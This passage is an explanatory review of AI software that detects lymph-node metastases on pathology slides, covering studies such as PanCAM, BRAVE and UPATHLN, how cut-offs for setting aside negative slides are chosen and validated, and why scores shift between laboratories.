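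Whether dropping IHC is worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm a missed micrometastasis does, which is uncertain. American guidelines already leave IHC optional, so the proposal is less radical than it sounds in the Netherlands. The researchers' argument about costs is strong, but two misses in ten is weak support for removing the check that caught both. A laboratory could instead stain one section per block where Utrecht stains five, which would cut the cost by four fifths and keep some protection against missing larger deposits.

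### Newer prospective studies

Several newer papers also describe their studies as prospective, but this can mean only that researchers collected the cases after finishing the software, not necessarily that pathologists used it to make diagnoses. *DeepLNM* (2026), for example, reports a prospective AUC of 0.845 in colorectal cancer, but its software combines tissue slides with CT scans and text to predict whether the cancer has spread. That is a different task from finding tumour on a lymph-node slide.

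A much larger project in China did test software on node slides. *Artificial intelligence-based pathological model for pan-cancer lymph node metastasis detection* (2026) describes PanCAM, a model trained on nine common cancers. The prospective part covered 1,389 patients at nine hospitals. PanCAM's sensitivity ranged from 93% to 100% across hospitals. The lowest figure has a confidence interval of 78% to 99%, about what 28 correct out of 30 would give. PanCAM also found metastases that pathologists had missed in 21 patients, 1.5% of those in the prospective part.

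Those 21 patients are good evidence that the software can detect metastases that pathologists miss in ordinary work at nine hospitals instead of one. But the sensitivities are for PanCAM alone. A pathologist using it might not identify all 21, since in CONFIDENT-B a micrometastasis was missed even though the AI had marked it. The abstract also gives no specificity, so it is unclear how many false alarms pathologists would have to examine to find them.

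The closest successor to CONFIDENT-B is a study of MetAssist 1.0, a program that searches HE slides for metastases of colorectal cancer. Yesil (2026) summarises the study, published in *eBioMedicine*, in *Prospective MetAssist 1.0 Clinical Evaluation for Colorectal Nodal Metastases*. The researchers assessed whether the program was practical to use in routine pathology work, with pathologists still verifying the results. Yesil does not report the number of patients, sensitivity or reading time, so the summary shows that using the program this way is feasible but not that it improves diagnosis. Differences between hospitals in how they prepare and scan slides remain an obstacle.

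Colorectal cancer is a sensible place to try AI prescreening because it could save pathologists more searching there. Fayzullin and colleagues note that the UK's Royal College of Pathologists recommends examining at least 12 nodes per patient, about seven times as many as in the average Utrecht specimen.

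## Choosing a score below which slides are set aside as negative

In CONFIDENT-B and the reader studies, a pathologist opened every slide, whatever its AI score. A laboratory could save much more time if nobody had to open the slides least likely to contain cancer. It would need a lower cut-off, a score below which it sets a slide aside as a "typical negative". An upper cut-off can do the same for obvious positives. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported in 2023 that their program could spare pathologists 80–92% of negative slides without missing a metastasis, but they seem to have picked the cut-offs after seeing the results. The American rules and the European products described below leave the diagnosis to a pathologist.

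### How to choose the cut-off

1. Run the software on a validation set, which is a collection of slides that it did not see in training and whose correct diagnosis is known. Each slide gets one score.
2. Decide what sensitivity to keep, and find the highest cut-off that keeps it.
3. Lock the cut-off, along with the version of the software.
4. Apply both to slides from new patients, preferably at other hospitals, and count the positive slides that fall below the cut-off.

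In symbols, the second step looks for

$$c^* = \max\left\{c : \frac{\text{positive slides scoring } c \text{ or more}}{\text{all positive slides}} \ge Se_{\text{required}}\right\}$$

The highest cut-off that keeps a given sensitivity depends only on the scores of the positive slides. Suppose there are 200 positive slides, and their three lowest scores are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11. To keep 100% sensitivity, the cut-off can be no higher than 0.02. To keep 99%, it can rise to 0.11, which wrongly sets aside two positive slides but may also set aside many more negative ones.

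Requiring 100% sensitivity makes the cut-off depend on a single slide, the lowest-scoring one labelled positive. That slide might contain only five tumour cells, or it might be a mislabelled normal slide, yet its low score could mean that pathologists have to read hundreds of normal slides. Allowing a few misses makes the cut-off more stable and spares pathologists more slides, but the missed tumours harm some patients.

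### A worked example

Among 1,000 slides, 200 of them positive, a cut-off with 99% sensitivity that sets aside 80% of negative slides would set aside 640 negative slides and 2 positive ones. These rates are realistic, since LYDIA correctly classified 83–88% of negative slides at a cut-off that detected 99% of positive ones.

| | Metastasis present | No metastasis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside | 2 | 640 | 642 |
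| Left for the pathologist | 198 | 160 | 358 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The pathologist has 64% fewer slides to read, and the share with metastasis rises from 20% to 55%. Of the slides set aside, 99.7% are truly negative.

A pathologist might have missed the two positive slides in the set-aside pile anyway. Suppose that a pathologist reading all 1,000 slides would find 180 of the 200 positives. If both set-aside positives are among the 20 missed, sensitivity stays at 90%. If neither is, the pathologist finds 178, and sensitivity falls to 89%. The actual loss is probably between these two, because deposits that the software scores low are often small or faint, and pathologists tend to miss those too.

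False positives are unlikely to fall in proportion to the workload. A pathologist with a specificity of 95% would make 40 false-positive calls on the 800 negative slides. The 160 negative slides that remain after prescreening are the ones the software scored as most like cancer. If clusters of histiocytes mislead pathologists as well as the software, most of the 40 false positives will be among them. In the worst case all 40 will be, and the pathologist's specificity on the remaining slides will be only 75%.

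### Why the test needs new slides

If researchers set the cut-off at the score of the lowest-scoring positive slide and then measure sensitivity on the same slides, they will get 100%. This would happen even if the software scored slides at random, although it would then set aside very few negative slides.

The size of this effect follows from a simple argument about ranks. Suppose the researchers choose a cut-off that misses $k$ of $n$ positive slides, so that it sits at the next-lowest score. A new positive slide from the same source is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, and it falls below the cut-off if it takes one of the lowest $k+1$:

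$$P(\text{new positive slide falls below the cut-off}) = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

The adjusted miss rate is calculated by adding one to both the number of missed slides and the number of positive slides. If the validation set has 200 positive slides and two are missed, the adjusted rate is 3/201, or 1.5%, compared with an observed rate of 1.0%. If it has 20 positive slides and none are missed, the adjusted rate is 1/21, or 4.8%, compared with an observed rate of 0%.

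If the validation set is large, chance alone causes limited error. The bigger risk is that new slides come from a different scanner, laboratory or mix of patients, which the formula doesn't account for. With the breast-sample program mentioned earlier, the share of cases below the cut-off that were truly negative fell from 100% to 95.3% on new cases.

Choosing between programs has the same effect as choosing between cut-offs. In *Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of lymph node metastasis*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared seven designs, each with four ways of turning image patches into numbers. With one of these ways, both their own design and an older one, TransMIL, separated negative slides from positive ones without error in ten-fold cross-validation, in which a program trained on nine tenths of the slides classifies the remaining tenth. But the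 best of 28 combinations on one collection of slides will usually do a little worse on the next collection.

*Artificial Intelligence for Preoperative Prediction of Lymph Node Metastasis*, a review of programs that use scans of tongue cancer, marks down one study because it is unclear how the researchers chose their threshold, and another because it had no independent test set.

### What "no misses" can prove

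Suppose that a locked cut-off misses none of $n$ positive slides in a proper test. If its true miss rate is $m$, each positive slide has a probability of $1-m$ of scoring above it, and all $n$ do so with probability $(1-m)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the miss rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

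The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-m)$ is close to $-m$ when $m$ is small.

| Positive slides, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| 49 | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first row is the bladder-cancer test by Gorczynski and colleagues. Their interval for sensitivity starts at 82.4%, which allows a miss rate of up to 17.6% instead of 14.6%. The two figures differ only by convention, because a two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end and so uses 0.025 in place of 0.05. The second row is the size of the CAMELYON16 test set. A program that found all 49 positive slides in that set could still have a miss rate of one in 17.

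The averages published by Sun and colleagues are consistent with a collection containing roughly 430 positive slides, so missing none of them would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 0.7%.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one miss and 6.3/n after two. In the worked example, two misses among 200 positive slides give an observed sensitivity of 99%, but the true sensitivity could be as low as 97%.

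The formula treats every positive slide as an independent draw from the same pool. Slides from one patient's cancer tend to look alike, so the effective $n$ is smaller than the number of slides. Large deposits also add to $n$, but they are easy to detect and so reveal little about whether small ones are missed. If 240 of 300 positive slides have macrometastases, only the other 60 test detection of small deposits, and finding all 60 gives a limit of 5% for those deposits.

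The same limit holds when researchers set the cut-off at the lowest score among $n$ positive slides. The true miss rate can exceed $m$ only if all $n$ slides score above the level below which a fraction $m$ of all positive slides fall, which again has probability $(1-m)^n$. A sensitivity of 100% on the slides used to set the cut-off is therefore some evidence of a low miss rate, provided that future slides come from the same source.

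A laboratory that had stopped reading typical negatives would also find it hard to notice that something had gone wrong. In the worked example, two of the 642 slides set aside are positive. The laboratory would have to read about 960 randomly chosen typical negatives to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one positive. It could do that over a year or so, but it would discover the problem late, and the checking would reduce the saving.

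### The bladder-cancer model

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-based model for lymph node metastases detection on whole slide images*, describe a program that detects metastases in pelvic lymph nodes from patients who had their bladders removed. They used 7,991 slides from 998 patients at five hospitals, and 268 patients (27%) had metastases. The AUC ranged from 0.978 to 0.998 across five validation sets.

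They then tested pathologists on a selection of difficult cases from those sets.

| | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior pathologists | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Senior pathologists | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| Program alone | | 98.3% |

The percentages and their confidence intervals are consistent with 120 positive slides, each read by three juniors and three seniors. If those counts are right, the juniors' misses fell with AI from 34 to 17 out of 360 readings, and the seniors' from 19 to 5. The program alone missed two of the 120 slides. Juniors using AI missed a larger share, so they must have overlooked or rejected some tumour that the program had detected.

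CancerNetwork's *AI-Based Model Demonstrates Potential Clinical Application in Bladder Cancer* gives P values of less than 0.0001 for the juniors and 0.00012 for the seniors. The seniors' value matches 2 × (1/2)¹⁴, the probability that 14 changed readings would all go the same way if each were equally likely to change for better or worse. So the seniors appear to have gained 14 detections with AI and lost none, whereas the Ohio State totals could hide gains and losses that cancel out. The calculation treats the readings as independent, though several of the 14 may have been of the same slide.

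The claim about setting slides aside has much weaker support than the reader results. Wu and colleagues report that the program would let pathologists exclude 80–92% of negative slides while keeping 100% sensitivity. They base this on ROC curves, and their abstract includes no cut-off fixed in advance for this purpose. They can't mean the program's working cut-off, because at that cut-off the program missed 1.7% of the positive slides among the difficult cases, which came from the validation sets.

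The published range most likely comes from finding the point on each set's ROC curve where sensitivity first reaches 100% and reading off the share of negative slides that score below it. Every ROC curve has such a point, but a hospital has to choose one cut-off before it knows which slides contain metastases. Using the lowest of the five cut-offs would have kept every metastasis in all five sets, but it would have set aside fewer negative slides in the other four than the published range suggests.

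There were also too few patients to show that misses would be very rare. Even if all 268 patients with metastases had been in the validation sets and the program had missed none of them, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 1.1%, or about one patient in 90. The range of 80–92% is good evidence that the program gives most clean slides lower scores than almost any slide with tumour, but it doesn't measure what happens when a hospital uses a locked cut-off.

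### Missed slides and missed patients

The same group's prostate-cancer program comes closer to a real test, because the researchers published the counts for each hospital. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An artificial intelligence model for detecting pathological lymph node metastasis*, used 8,158 slides from 1,297 patients. They chose the cut-off with the best F2 score:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \cdot PPV \cdot Se}{4 \cdot PPV + Se}$$

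This gives more weight to sensitivity than to positive predictive value, but it doesn't guarantee any particular sensitivity. The researchers wanted the program to draw attention to suspicious areas and did not propose leaving slides unread.

On 4,560 slides from four other hospitals, 3,582 negative slides and 20 positive ones scored below the cutoff. Setting these aside would have left a pathologist with 958 slides to read, 73% of them positive. It would also have missed 2.8% of the positive slides, nearly three times the rate in the worked example.

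The false-alarm rate rose from 2.4% on the training slides to 6.8% at the other hospitals. Differences between scanners may be part of the reason. Three of the four hospitals used a different scanner model from the one used for the training slides, and their specificities were 92.1%, 92.7% and 93.1%. The fourth used the same scanner model and reached 95.6%. With only four hospitals, this could also be a coincidence.

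In a reader test with 538 slides, 58 of them positive, two junior pathologists each found six more positive slides with the program's help, and two seniors each found one more. None of the four made more false-positive calls. Their reading times fell by 27–34% with the program, but all four had already read the slides without it.

Treatment depends on the patient's diagnosis, so the number of missed patients matters more than the number of missed slides. Across all its datasets, the program missed 25 of 994 positive slides (2.5%) but only 4 of 331 patients with metastases (1.2%). These patients had three positive slides on average, and a patient still counts as positive if the program finds one of them. The patient-level result was no worse at the four outside hospitals, where the program missed 2 of 222 patients.

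The miss rate can be higher for patients than for slides. For example, 50 patients might have ten positive slides each and another 50 only one. If the program misses three slides, all from patients with only one, it misses 0.5% of the positive slides and 3% of the patients. Patients with a single small deposit are most at risk of being missed. The original pathology reports had missed tumour in 28 of the 331 patients, all with nothing larger than a micrometastasis, and the program found tumour on only 30 slides from those patients. Missed slides can also matter in a patient who is already positive, when the stage depends on the number of affected nodes.

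The savings are also smaller when counted by patient instead of by slide. A patient can get a negative report without a pathologist opening a slide only if all the patient's slides are below the cut-off. Bladder-cancer patients had eight slides on average. If the program sets aside 80% of negative slides and the false alarms are spread at random, only 17% of patients with eight slides and no metastasis would have all eight below the cut-off. If it sets aside 92%, this rises to 51%. These percentages would be higher if the false alarms clustered in a few patients.

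Setting slides aside saves time, but the gain in sensitivity comes from pathologists paying attention to the program's marks, which they can do while still reading every slide. Routine reports missed 28 of the 331 patients with metastases (8.5%), and 10 of the 28 had a recurrence within five years. The program missed only four patients (1.2%) and found all 28, which is the best argument for giving software more responsibility. The pathologists must therefore have found the four it missed. If they read every slide with the program's help, they could in principle find all 331 patients. If they read only the slides it called positive, they could find at most 327, and if its marks didn't help them at all, they would find 299, four fewer than they originally did.

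The true number of misses could be somewhat higher. Two senior pathologists set the reference standard, and they used IHC only if they disagreed or one of them asked for it. If both overlooked a deposit, the slide would be counted as negative, and setting it aside would count as correct.

### PanCAM

PanCAM is the same group's newest program. *Artificial intelligence-based pathological model for pan-cancer lymph node metastasis detection* (2026) describes a dataset of 69,502 slide images and 153,985 nodes from 9,256 patients at 17 Chinese hospitals. Of these patients, 3,486 (37.7%) had metastases.

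| Part of the study | Patients | Source | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,303 | Sun Yat-sen Memorial Hospital | |
| Internal validation | 558 | The same hospital | 97–100% across 16 hospitals, including the external ones |
| External validation | 6,006 | 15 other hospitals | (as above) |
| CAMELYON16 | 399 slides | The Netherlands | 96% |
| Prospective validation | 1,389 | Nine hospitals | 93–100% |

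On 24 rare cancers that its training did not include, PanCAM's sensitivity was 98% (95% confidence interval 95% to 100%). The results are consistent across many hospitals, but even the best prospective result, 100% at one hospital, has an interval that starts at 98%, so it does not rule out a miss rate of 2%.

The abstract omits PanCAM's specificity, so readers cannot work out how many negative slides it would set aside. The sensitivities alone are little evidence of whether PanCAM could work as a filter, because a program that called every slide positive would have a sensitivity of 100% without setting any aside.

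PanCAM found metastases that pathologists had missed in 21 patients in the prospective part and 120 in the retrospective part. Wondfo (2026), an investor in CellsVision, the company behind PanCAM, reports that the 120 were 4.0% of the patients with metastases. That implies about 3,000 patients with metastases in the retrospective part and leaves just under 500 for the prospective part, so the 21 would also be roughly 4%. The similar rates make the finding more credible, because the retrospective rate alone might have reflected unusually careless reporting in the past.

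Wondfo also states that the prospective work added an average of 13 seconds per patient. Over 1,389 patients that comes to five hours, or about 14 minutes for each additional patient found. This would be very little extra time, but the figure comes from a company with a financial interest, and it is unclear what the 13 seconds include.

The published results do not include a test of pathologists reading with PanCAM's help because, according to the trial registration (Sun Yat-sen University's *Development and Prospective Validation of a Digital Pathology-based Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Model*), the program and the routine pathologists read the slides independently. If they disagree about a slide, senior pathologists discuss it, order IHC if necessary and make the final decision, which goes into the patient's report.

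In this arrangement the software is a second reader. This is probably the safest way to use such a program, and it can find patients like the 21, but pathologists still have to examine every slide. It is also an incomplete test of the lower cut-off, because the senior pathologists look again only after a disagreement. If PanCAM and the routine pathologist both miss a deposit, nobody discovers it, so the true sensitivity of both must be somewhat lower than the study can measure. A fairer test would apply IHC to a random sample of the slides that both had called negative.

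### Whether a negative slide may go unread

American rules define this kind of software as an aid that provides information "intended to assist the user in determining a pathology diagnosis" (eCFR, *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*). The definition doesn't cover a program that reports a node as negative on its own, so a company would need a different authorisation to sell one. The rule, FDA's *21 CFR § 864.3750* (2023), also requires performance tests, detailed labelling and a plan for managing risks.

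Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) reports only seven authorised algorithms that analyse whole-slide images, as of April 2026. The same consultancy's *AI in the Pathology Lab* describes four authorised products, three for prostate cancer and one for cervical samples, but none for lymph nodes.

Freund, Breimer and colleagues (2025) report in *Head to head comparison of 2 artificial intelligence tools* that the Visiopharm app and LYDIA are both certified for diagnostic use in Europe, and that certified tools are often limited to particular types of tumour. Both products show marked regions to a pathologist, and neither issues a negative report by itself. Kalykakis and colleagues describe LYDIA as a decision-support system.

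A laboratory can still use a lower cut-off to decide which slides a pathologist reads last, or how long to spend on them. At one minute per slide, the 1,000 slides in the worked example take 16.7 hours. If nobody opens the 642 typical negatives, the rest take 6 hours. If a pathologist spends ten seconds on each typical negative, the total is 7.8 hours, less than half the original time.

But a ten-second look is a weak safeguard. The CAMELYON16 panel spent about a minute on each slide and still missed most of the micrometastases, and a pathologist may read even less carefully if the software has already labelled the slide negative. The short look would probably satisfy the rule that a pathologist makes the diagnosis, but it would most likely not catch the two missed metastases.

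## Two cut-offs, uncertain slides and transfer to other cancers

With only a lower cut-off, a pathologist still fully reviews every slide that scores above it. An upper cut-off creates a third group, the typical positives, which score so high that metastasis is nearly certain. Only the slides between the two cut-offs need a full review. This works as long as new slides get the same kind of scores as the slides used to choose the cut-offs. In a large prospective test on breast biopsies they did not, and the lower cut-off would have excluded 15% of the cancers. UPATHLN, a program for lymph nodes, estimates when its predictions are likely to be wrong, to help catch such errors.

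### Why the two cut-offs follow different rules

In the earlier worked example of 1,000 slides, an upper cut-off might select 120 of the 200 positive slides and one negative slide.

| | Metastasis present | No metastasis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical negative | 2 | 640 | 642 |
| Full review | 78 | 159 | 237 |
| Typical positive | 120 | 1 | 121 |

If pathologists don't open the typical negatives, they will miss the two metastases among them. The false alarm among the typical positives is much less dangerous, because a pathologist still has to examine the slide and measure any tumour to determine the stage. It usually adds a few minutes of work or an IHC stain, and does real harm only if the laboratory acts on the score alone.

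A simple rule captures this difference. Suppose the software gave the true probability $p$ that a slide contains metastasis. Let $r$ be the cost of a full review, $M$ the harm from a missed metastasis and $F$ the harm from a false positive. If full review never makes mistakes, setting a slide aside is worthwhile when $pM < r$, and skipping the full review of a likely positive is worthwhile when $(1-p)F < r$. So

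$$\text{lower cut-off} = \frac{r}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{upper cut-off} = 1 - \frac{r}{F}$$

If missing a metastasis is 1,000 times as bad as having to review a slide, and a false positive is 50 times as bad, the cut-offs are 0.001 and 0.98. Scores from real software are rarely true probabilities, so researchers choose cut-offs by counting right and wrong calls on slides with a known diagnosis.

For the lower cut-off, they usually require a high NPV or a high sensitivity. Sensitivity is the safer guide if prevalence may change, because NPV changes with it. For the upper cut-off, they require a high PPV. Its sensitivity matters little, because the 78 positive slides that score below it still get a full review. PPV also depends on prevalence. If 5% of the slides had metastases instead of 20%, the PPV in this example would fall from 99.2% to about 96%.

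An upper cut-off saves little reading time, since large metastases are obvious within seconds, but it saves more by removing extra steps. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports results for a lung program tested on consecutive patients, using high-confidence cut-offs fixed before the test. These would have removed the second review for 68.8% of biopsies, with a PPV of 100%, and for 83.0% of frozen sections (tissue frozen and examined during an operation), with a PPV of 99.1%. They would also have deferred 44.5% of IHC orders with a PPV of 96.6%, so about one in 29 of those predictions was wrong. These results are for lung tumours, not lymph nodes.

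### BRAVE's locked cut-offs

*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (May 2026) describes the most detailed test of locked cut-offs. The researchers chose cut-offs for their program, BRAVE, on older cases and then ran it on consecutive new patients at three hospitals. It ran silently, so its results could not affect anyone's care.

For detecting cancer in biopsies, the researchers set the lower cut-off as high as they could while keeping an NPV of 100% on the older cases, and they required a PPV of 100% for the upper cut-off. They also tested BRAVE on HER2, a protein that some breast-cancer drugs target, where they accepted a PPV of 90% so that the upper cut-off would cover more patients. The other two tasks had only a lower cut-off. None of the four tasks involved reading lymph nodes. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

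| Task | New cases | Below the lower cut-off | NPV | Positive cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in biopsies | 882 | 678 | 95.3% | 32 of 212 (15.1%) |
| HER2 in biopsies | 112 | 23 | 95.7% | 1 of 36 (2.8%) |
| Cancer in frozen sections | 107 | 75 | 97.3% | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |
| Lobular or ductal cancer | 156 | 123 | 100% | 0 of 3 |

The paper describes the biopsy exclusions as safe, but an NPV of 95.3% here means that 32 women with cancer were among those whose biopsies nobody would have read. The NPV of 100% in the last row is weak evidence, because only three of the 156 cancers were lobular. Calling all 156 ductal would have given an NPV of 98.1%.

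The upper cut-offs made no errors on the new cases, but they selected only six biopsies for cancer and seven for HER2. Six correct calls out of six are compatible with a true PPV as low as 61%. The upper cut-off for cancer selected only 0.7% of the new biopsies. The researchers explain this low share as the intended result of a strict rule, but the same cut-off had selected 13.1% of biopsies in the older test cases.

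A better explanation is that the new cancers scored lower. The older test set contained about 27 cancers, of which 22 scored above the upper cut-off and none below the lower one. Of the 212 new cancers, six scored above the upper cut-off and 32 below the lower one. Chance may explain a little of this, since a test with a true miss rate of about 10% could still miss none of 27 cancers.

The new biopsies came from the same hospital as the old ones, so a change of laboratory cannot be the reason. The mix of diseases probably matters more. The older cases were all fibroadenoma, usual ductal hyperplasia (both benign) or invasive ductal carcinoma. Only 646 of the 882 new cases were in the study's prospective test of telling those three diagnoses apart. The other 236, including 52 cancers, presumably had diagnoses that were not in BRAVE's training data for this task.

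### The same method on lymph nodes

The researchers also tested a lower cut-off on frozen sections of lymph nodes, but only retrospectively. They chose it using 100 cases at one hospital, where it set aside 61 cases, one of them with metastasis. Applied unchanged at two other hospitals, it had NPVs of 96.4% and 96.9%, but the program missed 8 of 63 cases with metastases at one and 3 of 41 at the other. Overall, it missed 10.6% of the cases with metastases, far more than a laboratory could accept for slides that nobody reads.

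The true result may be worse, although the program might do better on ordinary HE slides because freezing distorts tissue. The paper also gives a combined NPV of 92.2% for 653 outside cases, but the two hospitals had fewer than 500 between them, so the table row must include other cases or contain a mistake.

### Confident errors and uncertain errors

Suppose the lower cut-off is 0.05. If a slide with metastasis scores 0.4, the error is uncertain, and the slide goes to a pathologist who can correct it. The zone between the cut-offs exists to catch such errors. If the slide scores 0.01, the error is confident, and the laboratory sets the slide aside. Lowering the cut-off enough to catch this error would return many normal slides to the pathologist.

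Confident errors are common on unfamiliar tissue, partly because the softmax scores for tumour and normal tissue must add up to 1, with no option for "neither". A rare tumour that looks unlike anything in the training slides can therefore score 0.99 for normal tissue, the same as a node full of ordinary lymphocytes.

Differences in staining and flaws in slide preparation can also cause confident mistakes, according to Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center. Its researchers helped develop TRUECAM, a system that detects slides outside a program's scope and withholds a classification so that a pathologist decides. The team tested it mainly on lung cancer.

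### How UPATHLN refers uncertain nodes

Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *High-sensitivity pan-cancer AI assessment of lymph node metastasis via uncertainty quantification*, built a similar safeguard for lymph nodes in 2026. They used 26,229 nodes from patients with 14 types of cancer. Zuraw, in *UPATHLN*, a podcast episode about the paper, describes the steps:

1. The program finds each lymph node on the slide and cuts away the surrounding fat.
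2. A general pathology model turns the node into a set of features at two magnifications, and a classifier uses them to estimate the probability of metastasis.
3. A separate module uses the same features to predict how wrong the classifier is likely to be.
4. A pathologist reviews the node if the classifier calls it positive or the module flags it as uncertain. Only a node that is both negative and certain skips review.

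The module's estimate is a predicted loss. Loss is the penalty that a program receives in training for a wrong answer, and in its usual form it is

$$\ell = -\ln(\text{probability given to the correct answer})$$

A classifier has a loss of 0.01 when it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, and a loss of 4.6 when that probability is only 0.01. During training the researchers know the correct answers, so the module can learn which features tend to accompany large losses. For a new node, the module has to predict the loss from the features alone.

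The researchers froze the classifier before training the uncertainty module, so that this training could not make the classifier's diagnoses worse. Running several classifiers and treating their disagreement as uncertainty would have taken far more computing on images this large. The researchers also used the uncertainty estimates to reduce labelling work. Over five rounds, pathologists labelled the slides with the most uncertain results, and the researchers trained the program on them.

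In an independent test on more than 16,000 nodes, the classifier alone missed 60 metastases and the module flagged all 60. Wang and colleagues call this a "conditional sensitivity" of 100%, which assumes that the pathologist who reviews a flagged node finds the metastasis. If pathologists overlooked one in ten of these difficult nodes, six metastases would still go unreported. The figure measures how well the program sorts nodes, and the final diagnosis could be less accurate.

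The result is strong as a test of sorting. If the classifier and the module together missed no metastases among 16,000 nodes, the true rate of such misses is probably no higher than about three in 16,000 nodes, at least for similar nodes. Flagging nodes at random could not have produced this result, because pathologists needed to review only 26.8% of the negative nodes.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the uncertainty module. Lowering the classifier's own cut-off and reviewing more nodes could also catch all 60 metastases. The module would be useful if that meant reviewing more than 26.8% of the negative nodes, but neither the abstract nor Zuraw's summary reports this comparison. The bladder-cancer program by Wu and colleagues excluded 80–92% of negative slides with a single cut-off, though on only one type of cancer and apparently with cut-offs chosen after the results were known.

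As with the bladder-cancer program, the saving per patient would be much smaller. If flags and false positives occurred at random, only about 2% of patients with 12 negative nodes would have none of them reviewed.

### Cancers the program had not seen

Wang and colleagues excluded seven types of cancer from the training slides, including thyroid, pancreatic, kidney and penile cancer. The classifier, the module or both caught every metastasis from these seven types.

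According to Zuraw, the module flagged between 5% and 10% of nodes for review in most of the unseen cancers, but 30.2% in penile cancer, where the false-positive rate also rose to 20%. Such a safeguard should flag more nodes when the tissue is unfamiliar, because the extra review takes the pathologist's time but still protects the patient.

The module also flagged 32.6% of nodes from lung-cancer patients, often because of anthracotic pigment, the black soot that collects in the lymph nodes of smokers and people who breathe polluted air. The pigment is not a sign of cancer. A high predicted loss means that the classifier may be wrong, not that metastasis is likely. Because the module flags so many of these nodes, a hospital with many lung-cancer patients would save less time.

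The module and the classifier use the same features. If those features miss what is unusual about a tumour, the classifier can be wrong without the module predicting a large loss. The results on the seven unseen cancers are good evidence that this is uncommon, but they cannot rule it out for other cancers.

### Two certified programs on six cancers

The same question of transfer applies to marking programs. According to The ASCO Post's *AI based model for nodal metastasis detection using whole slide images*, the bladder-cancer program was also tested on breast and prostate cancer. Transfer also matters financially to laboratories, because buying a separate product for each cancer is expensive.

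In *Head-to-Head Comparison of 2 Artificial Intelligence Tools for Detecting Lymph Node Metastases*, Flach, Samuels and colleagues (2025) compared the Visiopharm app with LYDIA on cancers inside and outside their certified uses. They used slides from 455 patients with lymph-node metastases from melanoma or from colorectal, head and neck, lung, vulvar or breast cancer. They measured false alerts on 1,012 slides without tumour.

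Both programs had excellent sensitivity for macrometastases in all six cancers. LYDIA was slightly more sensitive for micrometastases and isolated tumour cells, particularly in lung cancer and melanoma. The abstract gives no figures for these results, so the size of the difference is unclear. The researchers also calculated sensitivity per case, which can be higher than sensitivity per slide because a patient may have tumour on several slides.

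False alerts were a bigger problem. Both programs produced many, and the Visiopharm app generally produced more, especially in lung and breast cancer, even though Visiopharm had trained it on breast cancer. Flach and colleagues also found high rates for LYDIA in lung cancer, although it is certified for that cancer. Certification for a type of cancer therefore does not guarantee few false alerts. Soot may contribute to the false alerts in lung nodes, as it did for UPATHLN, but the abstract does not give a cause.

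Flach and colleagues conclude that one program may be enough for several cancers. That is reasonable for marking, where a pathologist reads every slide and can dismiss false alerts, although dismissing them may use up the time saved. But one cut-off for setting slides aside may not suit all six cancers. A cut-off strict enough for melanoma could return most of the negative lung slides to the pathologist.

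### Why scores shift between laboratories

BRAVE's frozen-section results show how much a fixed cut-off's miss rate can vary between hospitals. The researchers chose a lower cut-off for breast tumours at one hospital, where it missed no cancers in the test set, and applied it to older cases elsewhere. It missed 4 of 567 cancers (0.7%) at one hospital, 7 of 43 (16%) at another, and 1 of 25 (4%) in a group that combined two more. The cut-off was 0.961, so the program treated a case with a cancer score of 0.95 as low-risk, although the same score can correspond to a different risk of cancer in slides other than those used to choose the cut-off.

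Laboratories use different stain recipes and cut sections to different thicknesses, and scanners differ in colour and sharpness. All of this changes the numbers that a program calculates from the same kind of tissue. The effect is easiest to see by rewriting the softmax formula in terms of $d$, the raw output for tumour minus the one for normal tissue:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose a paler stain lowers $d$ by 1 on every slide. A slide with metastasis that would have scored 0.05 now scores 0.019, which is below a cut-off of 0.03. The order of the slides hasn't changed, so the AUC is the same. A program can therefore have an excellent AUC at a new hospital and still miss metastases at its locked cut-off.

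Software can adjust an image's colours to match the training slides, but *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement*, a study of liver tissue, describes the effect on accuracy as limited. It suggests that combining several models trained on varied slides may be more robust. Automatic quality checks can detect folds, pen marks and blurred areas, but are not designed to measure general differences in staining between laboratories.

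Leaving difficult slides out of a study can also hide the problem. Vazzano and colleagues excluded slides with artefacts, dead tissue or poor staining from their test of the Visiopharm app. A laboratory that sorts slides automatically would have to send such slides to a pathologist or find out how the program scores them.

### How a laboratory can recheck a cut-off

Before using a cut-off, a laboratory should test it on its own slides. Showing a miss rate under 1% takes about 300 positive slides without a miss. Utrecht found only 59 specimens with metastases in the eight months of CONFIDENT-B, so most laboratories would have to use slides from their archives. These should include plenty of small deposits and come from each type of cancer the laboratory plans to sort.

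When a laboratory replaces its scanner, it can scan the same glass slides on the old and new machines. The tissue and stain are identical, so if a slide crosses a cut-off, the scanning caused it. To test a new stain, the laboratory can stain neighbouring sections from the same blocks with the old and new stains, although a tiny deposit may be in only one of the sections.

Between these checks, the laboratory can track the share of slides in each zone, which requires no extra diagnoses. If typical negatives normally make up 64% of slides and the laboratory scans 500 slides a week, chance alone would move that share by about four percentage points either way, or somewhat more because slides from one patient tend to be alike. A larger change could mean scores have shifted or the mix of patients has changed.

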